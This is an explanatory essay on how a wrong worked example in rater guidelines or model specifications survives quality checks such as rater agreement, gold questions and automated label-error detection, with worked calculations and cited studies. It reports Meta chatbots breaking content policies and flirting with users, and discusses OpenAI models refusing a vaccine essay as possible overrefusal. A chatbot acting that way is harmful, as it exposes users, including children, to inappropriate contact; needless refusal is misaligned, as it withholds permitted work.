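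Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and an expert witness for New Mexico, cited Meta's own tests, in which chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta had not released the product tested, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). A chatbot that breaks its policies this often has not learned them well, so a bad example may not be the cause of any particular bad answer. The figure could also understate the problem. If the testers graded answers against the leaked standards, they would have counted romantic conversations with children as passes.

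Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie and other characters were still flirting with users and proposing dates. This was consistent with the standards, which allowed romance with adults and had no rule against inviting them out. It doesn't show that the standards caused the behavior, because a chatbot rewarded for keeping people engaged might do the same under any guideline.

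Stone's statement to Reuters was about the text of the standards and did not mention discarding labels or retraining models that had already learned from the entries. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version. That protects teenagers from whatever the companions had learned, but it makes the effect of correcting the standards harder for outsiders to measure. Meta could measure part of that effect by having contractors label the same old answers under both versions of the guidelines and comparing the results.

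## Why routine quality checks miss a wrong example

Companies routinely check raters' labels, usually by comparing them with another rater's labels, a preset answer or a senior reviewer's verdict. If everyone involved has read the same wrong example, their verdicts will match and the checks will miss the error.

### What the checks measure

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the common quality checks. Several raters label the same item, managers measure how often the raters agree, and a majority vote decides the final label. Raters also answer gold questions, which have known answers, and experts or managers inspect a sample of the finished labels.

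Klie and colleagues call labels accurate if they "adhere to the guidelines and the desired outcome." When an example in the guidelines is wrong, a label can't adhere to both. Routine quality checks then measure only whether raters followed the guidelines, unless someone knows the desired outcome from another source. Klie and colleagues also warn that agreement among raters does not show whether a guideline captures what its authors wanted.

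*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 papers and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It sorts annotation problems into five sources: annotators who do not follow the instructions, unclear instructions, items that contain too little information, subjective questions, and the wrong kind of annotator. None of these covers instructions that are clear but wrong. A rater who accepts "Trombonists can't count to five" because of the faulty accordion entry has followed the instructions, and a manager might blame the rater who rejects it.

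Agreement can even rise because raters have moved to a different standard. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a study of toxic language, raters with written criteria agreed with each other more than raters without them did. But agreement between the two groups was even lower than agreement among the raters without criteria. The agreement figures alone could not show which standard was better.

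### Agreement and majority vote

In the forum example, three raters each label all 10,000 posts, including the 200 that the accordion entry wrongly marks acceptable. Each rater follows the guideline but makes a mistake in applying it 10% of the time, independently of the others. Such a mistake produces the wrong label on 9,800 posts but the right label on the 200, because the accordion entry is wrong.

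Two raters agree if neither slips or both do:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The majority departs from the guideline if at least two of the three slip:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| | Other 9,800 posts | 200 posts under the wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels that are wrong | 10% | 90% |
| Pairs of raters who agree | 82% | 82% |
| Posts on which all three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Posts with a wrong majority label | About 274 | About 194 |

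Raters agree at the same rate in both groups, so the company can't detect the problem from agreement. Yet the 200 posts, 2% of the total, account for about 41% of the wrong final labels. Using five raters per post would reduce the errors on the other posts from 274 to 84, but increase those on the 200 from 194 to 198.

The company could send every split vote, about 27% of posts, to a senior reviewer. If the reviewer made no careless mistakes but followed the same guideline, almost all of the 200 posts covered by the wrong example would still be decided wrongly, while only about ten errors would remain among the other posts. A reviewer who knew the intended policy would correct the 54 split votes among the 200 and might report the wrong example. The other 146 would already have passed with three wrong votes each. Similarly, two moderators agreed on the wrong decision about the Öcalan post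 on Instagram while Facebook's guidance lacked the relevant exception.

Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed also read some of the labels to see whether they looked right. This informal check could expose an absurd example, because the reader uses common sense as well as the guideline. But a random sample of 50 posts has a 36% chance of including none of the 200.

The calculation assumes that raters accept the wrong entry, but they may reject it if it seems implausible. In the dog experiment, many workers refused to count wolves as dogs. If only 60% of the labels on the 200 posts followed the entry, agreement on those posts would drop to 52%, though majority voting would still get about 130 of them wrong. Agreement across all 10,000 posts would fall only from 82% to 81.4%. To notice the problem, the company would have to measure agreement on this kind of post separately.

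### Gold questions

Gold questions can make a wrong example more harmful. Klie and colleagues mention that managers can use the guideline's own examples as test questions to check that workers have read them. If the forum did this, the accordion post would become a gold question with the answer "acceptable," and a rater who correctly rejected it would lose a point.

Suppose a test has 20 gold questions, two of them based on the wrong entry, and raters need 17 points to keep working. A rater who follows the entry and slips on 10% of questions has an 87% chance of passing. A rater who slips just as often but judges those two posts by the rule has a 51% chance. If the company starts with equal numbers of each, 63% of the raters left after one test will follow the entry, and 75% after two. Majority votes on the 200 posts will then be wrong 78% of the time, up from 50%. Agreement on those posts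 will also rise, from 50% to 58%, so the company will think quality is improving.

*Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a scheme in which each correct answer to a gold question multiplies a worker's reward. If the gold answer were wrong, workers would earn more by repeating the mistake.

Having experts write the gold answers does not solve the problem if they learned the policy from the same document as the raters. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models that grade text, a more experienced team trained on the project's guidelines labeled 210 items as a gold set. The raters matched this set 91% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that the raters understood the guidelines as well as the experienced team did. That conclusion is reasonable, but a wrong example that both groups followed would not have lowered the agreement rate.

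Gold answers can also come from earlier raters. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) recommends starting with a few gold questions and using workers' combined answers to produce more. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), researchers tested new workers with sentences from an older dataset, chosen because the original annotators had all agreed on them. In the forum calculation, keeping only unanimous labels removes scattered slips very well, but 99.9% of the unanimous labels on the 200 posts are wrong, while 99.9% of those on the other 9,800 are right. Reusing labels as gold is a documented practice, but the risk that a wrong example becomes a gold answer this way is an inference.

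A gold set with no question about musicians' intelligence would not penalize the careful rater, but it would not reveal the wrong entry either. For this reason, two of Harvey's interviewees stressed that gold labels must be representative.

### Software that looks for wrong labels

Software can check labels without asking more people. One widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) presented in *Confident Learning*. A model trained on part of the labeled data predicts labels for items it has not seen. From these predictions, the software estimates how many labels are wrong. It then calculates a margin for each item and flags that number of items, starting with the lowest:

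margin = P(given label) − highest P(any other label)

Suppose raters carelessly label "Drummers are all thieves" acceptable, and the model gives that label a probability of 5%. The margin is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, so the software will probably flag the post. For the 200 posts under the wrong entry, however, majority voting has produced about 194 wrong labels and six right ones. A model that has learned this pattern will give "acceptable" a probability of about 97% for such posts, so the wrong labels have a margin of +0.94 and the right ones −0.94. The software would flag the six correct labels, and a company that accepted its suggestions would end up with all 200 wrong.

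Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true category. This is often sensible, since people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. But the assumption doesn't hold for the accordion entry, which affects only unacceptable posts that resemble it.

The method does find many ordinary errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to ten popular datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item that the researchers checked. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, which implied that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher because nobody reviewed the items the software had not flagged. Larger models also reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones, which would make those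 errors harder to find with a larger model.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compares different kinds of human error. It tests a method that ranks items by how unlikely the given label is according to a language model, using tweets in which annotators had labeled each word's part of speech. In one version of the data, 5% of the labels were errors based on individual workers' disagreements. After automatic correction, a model's measured accuracy was 92.9%, almost the same as its true accuracy of 93.0%.

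In another version, Chong and colleagues used the crowd's majority label for the 20.46% of the data where it differed from the experts' label. After automatic correction, measured accuracy was 88.5%, but true accuracy was 82.0%, no better than before. Many of the crowd's shared mistakes remained in the test data, so the model was scored as correct when it repeated them. The two versions had different error rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared mistakes.

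The largest test of patterned errors is Larson and Leach's *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach wrote some, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, often in a consistent direction. Of the pages wrongly labeled as letters, 84% were memos.

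Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models. The review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful, but the software estimated only 2.0% to 6.0%. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of those labels, depending on the model. The most accurate model found the fewest, which would fit with it having learned the mistakes best, but the other ten models show no clear trend between accuracy and the share found.

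About half of the errors were pages that fitted no category, and software might miss those for other reasons. But the software did about as badly on pages with a clear correct category, finding 11.1% to 26.1% of the errors. The best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels, so it must match at least 89% of the labels that the review found wrong. These errors came from missing definitions, not from a wrong worked example, but they show that software can miss a consistent mistake even when it is common.

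Newer detectors may do better. The method in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) found more mislabeled medical images than established methods did, without more false alarms. It compares each image with what is typical for each category. But it learns what is typical from the existing labels, so it would probably still work poorly where most labels of a particular kind are wrong.

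An AI judge that has not learned from the disputed labels avoids this problem, but it can miss errors for other reasons. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of images that are hard for models to classify. To check labels against a content policy, a judge would need to be told what the company intended, but giving it the guideline would also give it the wrong example.

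*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with measurements collected from scientific papers, argues that statistics alone cannot distinguish the truth from a systematic error shared by most of the values. It recommends using the laws of physics or records of where each value came from. Content policies have no equivalent of physics, so a company needs to know which entry led to a label and what policy that entry was supposed to express.

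### Old labels and copied guidelines

Correcting an entry in the guidelines does not change the labels raters have already produced, and companies and researchers often reuse labels. The documents in the RVL-CDIP dataset came from an archive whose tags its creators knew to be incomplete and sometimes wrong. Of 34 papers Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on this dataset.

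Old ratings may also train the systems that replace raters. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a WIRED report on internal documents, which suggest that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was using people's ratings to train a system to rate AI answers automatically. If some of those ratings followed a wrong example, the automatic rater could keep applying it after Google corrected the guideline. This consequence is inferred from the reported plan.

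Klie and colleagues suggest adapting an existing guideline for similar projects instead of writing a new one. This saves work, and the second team may notice mistakes that the first one missed. But if the second team copies a wrong example, a later correction to the original will not reach the copy. Klie and colleagues do not trace any example from one project to another, so the claim that wrong examples spread through copying is an inference. They also recommend trying out guidelines in a small pilot study first, but found that papers rarely mention doing so.

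### Raters who disagree with an example

Raters are well placed to notice a wrong example because they apply it to real posts. Klie and colleagues advise managers to ask raters whether the guidelines contain errors. But a manager who sees only the scores may treat a rater's objection as poor work. Harvey and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang and others on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Low agreement on that scale is more often caused by unclear instructions or items than by rater error.

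Raters may also worry about their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some of the dismissed workers believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and working conditions. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reports a similar allegation from former workers at Appen, another company that supplies raters. These workers' complaints were not about guidelines, and neither report establishes why they lost their jobs, so it is an inference that raters who fear dismissal also keep quiet about wrong examples. Direct evidence of discouragement comes from Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, whose managers did not want them to take questions to Facebook.

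### Labels made with AI tools

Raters who all ask the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct. In the forum calculation, suppose all three raters copy their labels from a model that is wrong on 10% of the other 9,800 posts. The final labels would have 980 errors instead of 274, while agreement would rise from 82% to 100%.

Some raters use AI tools to do their work. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a study in which 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarized medical abstracts, and some of the summaries showed signs of coming from ChatGPT. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said this happened "all the time." Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit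 the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Cox does not report how many labels came from AI or whether any followed a wrong example. The effect would depend on how raters used the tool. A rater who pasted in the whole guideline would give the model the wrong accordion entry as an in-context example, and the model might follow it. A rater who pasted in only the post would get a verdict based on the model's usual standards. If that verdict was right, the company would see a disagreement that could lead it to the wrong entry.

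OpenAI's internal instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Signs of AI use include repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. These signs may help with written critiques, but a one-word label has no style to examine, so speed is the only one reviewers can use.

Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This person's choices would often differ from everyone else's, so comparing raters with one another is a good way to catch them, but it works poorly on a group of raters who copy the same chatbot.

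## How organizations test, publish and correct their examples

Raters who have all learned a wrong example tend to agree with it, so a company has to check the example against an independent judgment, which can come from experts, language models or outside reviewers. Some of the methods below are documented practice and others are only recommendations. Each misses certain flaws.

### Blind relabeling

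In blind relabeling, a company uses its guideline's examples as test questions. An editor removes the verdicts and reasons, mixes the cases with new posts, and gives them all to experts, who label them independently using the rules. The people responsible for the policy then review each case where the experts' label differs from the guideline's verdict.

This is a recommendation. OpenAI has documented a similar process that uses a language model in place of the experts, but no company appears to have published results from testing its finished examples this way.

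Suppose a guideline has 100 examples, three of them wrong, and each expert applies the rules correctly 90% of the time. If the company flags an example for review whenever at least two of three experts disagree with it, it can expect to flag 2.9 of the three wrong examples and 2.7 correct ones. With a single expert, it would flag 2.7 wrong examples and 9.7 correct ones. Boundary cases are harder, and if experts are right only 70% of the time, a panel of three would flag about 2.4 wrong examples and 21 correct ones, so most of the work would be in reviewing the flagged examples.

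A mismatch may mean that the example is wrong, that the rule is unclear, or that the example reflects a decision missing from the rule. On the musicians' forum, experts given only the rule "no demeaning statements" might reject "We accordionists are all a bit dim," while the guideline accepts it because the owners decided to allow self-mockery. The owners can fix this mismatch by adding that decision to the rule.

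The experts must not already know the examples. A senior reviewer who has used the guideline for a year may remember its verdicts, or follow them without noticing, as many of Allen's participants did. New employees who have read only the rules would be a better choice.

Blind relabeling also misses an error that appears in both the rule and the example. Meta's leaked entries on romance with children included a permission and sample lines that matched it, so experts who followed the rule would have confirmed the lines as acceptable. A skewed selection of examples also passes the test, because each verdict is right. The new posts can reveal missing examples, since experts who disagree about a post have found a question the rules don't answer.

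### OpenAI's test with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a similar procedure for drafting policies:

1. Policy experts choose a small number of cases and label them according to a written policy.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same cases without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the differences, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify the policy where its definitions are ambiguous.
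4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied with the policy.

OpenAI said that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. On the musicians' forum, GPT-4 might label the accordion post acceptable and output the explanation that it is a joke about an instrument. The owners could then add to the policy that claims about players' intelligence count as demeaning.

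The procedure is better at finding unclear rules than wrong verdicts. OpenAI calls the experts' labels a "golden set" and describes revising the policy text. If an expert had mislabeled the accordion post as acceptable and GPT-4 had correctly rejected it, the team might rewrite a sound rule to fit the expert's mistake. A company could reduce this risk by asking someone to choose between the two labels without knowing which came from the expert. OpenAI did not publish the number of mismatches or how many were experts' errors.

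To check existing examples this way, a company also has to remove them from the policy text first. Otherwise, the text will contain the verdict the model is supposed to reach independently.

OpenAI found GPT-4 less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Current models are much more capable, but they can still apply their own standards when interpreting a policy. OpenAI warned that training can introduce biases into a model's judgments and recommended keeping people involved.

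### Using models to find unclear passages

A model can agree with the experts without relying on the policy. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small model for labeling content, warns that when a policy is ambiguous, a model can succeed by learning what kinds of content generally seem objectionable. The developers therefore trained their model on contradictory policies that gave the same content different labels, so that it had to follow each policy's text to label the content correctly.

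The forum could use the same idea as a test by writing a second policy that allows jokes about musicians' intelligence and checking whether the model then accepts the accordion post. If the model still rejects it, its earlier agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the original rule was clear.

The CoPE team also developed a method for finding ambiguity, called binocular labeling. The researchers wrote a policy and asked Claude 3 Opus to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning. Then they used a moderation tool based on GPT-4 to label the same content under both versions and reviewed the mismatches by hand. If a post gets different labels, the rule may be unclear, or the rewrite may have changed the rule's meaning. But a faithful rewrite keeps any wrong verdict in the policy's examples, so both versions would give the accordion post the same wrong label.

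Other researchers have used models to look for passages that contradict each other. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested this on privacy policies, where a company might promise to collect no personal information and then say that it collects email addresses. No combination of model and prompt found all the confirmed contradictions, and every contradiction was missed by at least one combination. The study therefore suggests using several prompts that give the model different context and pooling the results.

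Content guidelines are probably harder to check. The wording alone shows that the two statements about email addresses conflict, but a model has to apply the rule to the accordion post to detect that the verdict contradicts the rule.

Training sessions can reveal what a guideline leaves out. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study on labeling disease names in medical text, argues that a guideline is deficient if annotators need training beyond it. It recommends adding what annotators learn in training to the guideline, so that a language model can use it too. A company could start with the questions new raters ask most often. These would reveal missing examples, but not wrong examples that seem clear, because raters don't ask about those.

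Testing matters more when a company puts its policy directly in a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* notes that policy experts used to write guidelines for machine learning teams to implement, often with little collaboration between the two. Using a prompt speeds up corrections, but it also removes a stage where a rater or engineer might have noticed a mistake.

### Stress tests of model specifications

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in model specs by giving models requests that forced them to trade one value off against another. They took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests based on these pairs, including versions in which the user clearly favored one value, which produced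 more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 if it strongly opposed the value to 6 if it strongly favored it. The researchers measured disagreement as

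D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores

If five models score 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.0, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. If all five score 3 on both values, D is zero. Of 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models.

Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things. To connect disagreement to a particular document, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the only detailed specification public at the time. Three judge models read the whole specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table shows results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind. Answers that the judges found ambiguous count as failures.

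| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable under a consistent specification. If all fail, the specification may make incompatible demands. Such failures occurred in about 1.1% of all scenarios, 5% of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed, and 9.7% of those in the range with the most disagreement.

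The researchers read some of these scenarios and found problems in the specification. For example, it required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information, but did not specify which rule applies when a risky request could be legitimate research. The researchers did not measure how many of the failures were caused by such problems. Some scenarios may just have been difficult requests that every model handled badly.

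The judge models sometimes disagreed about how far a rule reaches. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer left out both topics but stated nothing false. o3 rated the answer compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. Overall, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between judges to find where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples. The new examples would cover boundary cases, where guideline writers are most likely to choose a wrong verdict.

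In another scenario, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this contradicts one of the specification's worked examples, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections. But the vaccine essay would have to defend a false claim, which the business plan need not do, and OpenAI may not have meant the example to cover such essays. The case shows how readers can disagree about what a correct example implies.

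The five models agreed about the vaccine essay, so looking for disagreement among them could not have revealed the problem. It would also fail to reveal a wrong example that all five had learned. The judges might miss the error too, because they read the complete specification, including its examples.

Comparing companies would work better for this purpose. If OpenAI's five models all scored 5 on some value and the other seven all scored 1, D would be zero among OpenAI's models but about 2.0 among all twelve. The researchers also looked for outliers, meaning answers that differed sharply from those of at least nine other models. That test would miss this pattern because each OpenAI model would differ from only seven others. Someone would still have to find out whether OpenAI intended the difference.

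### Publication and change logs

Publishing a guideline lets anyone check its examples. Copies of Google's rater guidelines leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, according to Rijo. Google then published a 43-page abridged version in 2013, when raters were using a 161-page text, and released the full document in November 2015.

Google says it makes some changes to the guidelines in response to problems in search results, such as the more detailed examples of misleading pages and hoaxes that it added in 2017. Other changes address ideas that raters find difficult. In 2020, it added guidance on when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful. Google says it rigorously tests all changes, but its explanation includes no test results. Raters' difficulties are a good guide to unclear rules, but they may not reveal examples that are clear but wrong.

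Google also says its public log describes changes in detail, but the current manual gives only a short summary of each update from the past two years. Neither the log nor Google's *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) identifies the outdated examples that Google removed, so a rater who remembers one can't tell whether Google removed it because its verdict was wrong or because Google had a better illustration.

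Outsiders can learn more by comparing editions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On October 19th* reported 3,635 differences between two editions in 2021. Of these, 1,975 were insertions, deletions or replacements, and the rest concerned styling and annotations. Google described most of that update as clearer language and better organization. That may be accurate, since a corrected typo and a reversed verdict each count as one difference. A more useful log would list each changed example with its old verdict, new verdict and the reason for the change.

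OpenAI publishes dated editions of its *Model Spec*, so researchers can say which edition they tested. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the 2025 revision was meant to cover every reason OpenAI's models should refuse a request. A user who gets an unexplained refusal can therefore look for the rule behind it, and report either a mistake by the model or a gap in the document.

Publication doesn't oblige a company to act on criticism. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, complained that many of its examples were too convenient to show how to handle a real conflict. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about the October 2026 version. The commentary on the 2025 revision also pointed out that a good public specification gives little assurance if the company uses a different one internally. OpenAI's contractors, for instance, work from instruction guides that became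 known through leaks.

### Reasons to keep examples secret

The main argument for keeping examples secret is that people could use them to evade the rules. An extremist can learn far more about which altered hate symbols will pass from a set of borderline images with verdicts than from a general ban. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to explain publicly how it chooses which symbols to ban and how it enforces the bans. In its status report for the second half of 2025, Meta replied that it was still considering how much detail to publish while protecting its internal systems.

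Google's experience suggests that outsiders study published guidelines for their own purposes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026) reports that Google employee John Mueller reminded people in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are not a guide to ranking. Publication also makes examples less useful as gold questions, because raters can look up the answers. Some examples also contain slurs or dangerous instructions that a company would not want to circulate.

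Secrecy also has drawbacks. It kept users from noticing that Facebook's Öcalan exception was missing, and Meta removed the entries on romance with children from its chatbot guidelines only after Reuters asked about them.

The argument that publishing examples helps people evade the rules is strongest for lists of symbols, coded phrases and detection methods. It is much weaker for an entry that permits a chatbot to flirt with a child, since publishing that entry would give evaders little new help and would let parents object. Companies can publish a case in general terms, without any slurs or instructions it contains, or show the full text to outside reviewers in confidence.

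Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues could check OpenAI's models against the company's specification because it was public. Companies that kept their specifications secret avoided that test, although their documents may have had more contradictions.

### Outside review

The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about particular posts, but its recommendations on Meta's rules are not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the Board decided that Facebook should remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Moderators need new guidance before they can apply a decision like this to other cases.

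The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which counted 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or work that Meta said it was already doing. That figure includes promises and claims that no change was necessary, so it is not a completion rate.

According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta's status report covers the 89 for which it had an update in the second half of the year.

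| Status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

"Complete" means that Meta considers its work finished, even if it did only part of what the Board asked. Of the 14 completed recommendations on transparency and policy, Meta classed 11 as implemented in part and three as implemented fully. In one case, the Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with Meta's new data library. Meta cited user feedback and improvements to the library when it closed the recommendation, but reported no survey. These 89 are not a random sample of all the recommendations, since Meta may have finished the easier ones earlier.

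The three recommendations that Meta implemented fully all came from a case about child marriage. Meta told its reviewers that forced marriage includes child marriage and gave them detailed examples of posts to remove. This is good evidence that outside review can lead a company to add missing worked examples. Meta did not report whether it had reconsidered older decisions or retested its classifiers.

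Meta also rejected the Board's request for a tool to correct notices that told users they had broken the wrong rule. It found that such mistakes were infrequent and decided that the tool was not worth the resources. Users who receive a wrong notice are less able to work out which rule or example led to the decision, so even a few such notices could hide a faulty entry.

Regulators and courts can require disclosures that a review board can only recommend. Meta now publishes figures on account restrictions and government requests in reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and it cites those reports in answer to several of the Board's recommendations. The figures count decisions but don't identify the examples that led to them. In US court testimony in 2023, Pandu Nayak, then a Google vice president, revealed how Google combines individual ratings into an overall score for its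 search results, according to Rijo. The Senate investigation of Meta's chatbots has asked for edit histories and evaluators' guidelines, which would be more useful for tracing a wrong example.

### What a complete correction involves

Suppose the musicians' forum discovers that its accordion entry is wrong. Replacing the entry protects new raters who read the revised guideline, but the old verdict may remain in other documents, in raters' memories, in stored labels and in models. A complete correction would therefore have four steps:

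1. **Replace the example.** The forum changes the verdict and the reason, and tells raters explicitly that "acceptable" has become "unacceptable." Without that notice, experienced raters may continue to follow the verdict they remember.
2. **Find the copies.** These may be in translations, training slides, model prompts, other teams' guidelines and gold questions. The forum has to correct the gold questions before raters start again.
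3. **Relabel the affected data.** If raters recorded which entry they relied on, the forum can search for those labels. Otherwise, it can look for posts similar to the example.
4. **Retrain and retest the models.** The test should use new posts, including harmless jokes about accordions, to check that the model hasn't started rejecting those as well.

In the earlier calculation, the wrong entry affected 200 of 10,000 posts, and about 194 of them had the wrong majority label. Suppose a search for the 500 posts most similar to the entry finds 190 of the 200. If three raters relabel all 500 under the corrected guideline and each makes a mistake 10% of the time, about five of the 190 will end up with the wrong majority label. Almost all of the ten posts that the search missed will keep their wrong labels, so about 15 of the 200 will still be wrong, down from 194. This takes 1,500 new labels,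 while relabeling every post would take 30,000.

The forum also has to track models trained on other models' labels. OpenAI's 2023 procedure, for example, includes an option to fine-tune a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

As far as public records show, no organization has documented all four steps for a single wrong example. The table lists some of the closest cases.

| Step | Documented practice | What is missing |
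|---|---|---|
| Replace the example | Google removes outdated examples, and Meta has added examples to reviewers' guidance | Google does not identify the removed examples or say whether any had a wrong verdict |
| Find the copies | Meta searched for lost policies and fixed two cases of outdated training material | Meta did not name the topics or mention gold questions |
| Relabel the data | Mu and colleagues at OpenAI corrected the skewed comparisons in their safety data | The cause was a gap in the instructions, not a wrong example |
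| Retrain and retest | Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot on the corrected data and measured its refusals | This was a research experiment, not the correction of a published guideline |

Meta explicitly declined the Board's request to remove training data affected by the missing Öcalan exception. Google's log and its explanation of how it revises the guidelines do not cover what happens to ratings made under an example it later removes.

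OpenAI tests its models against the *Model Spec*, but an overall compliance score is a poor way to check a single correction. If an example affects one test question in 200, correcting it can change the score by at most half a percentage point. The test's answer key must also include the corrected verdict. Otherwise, the retrained model's answers will count as wrong when they follow the new guideline.
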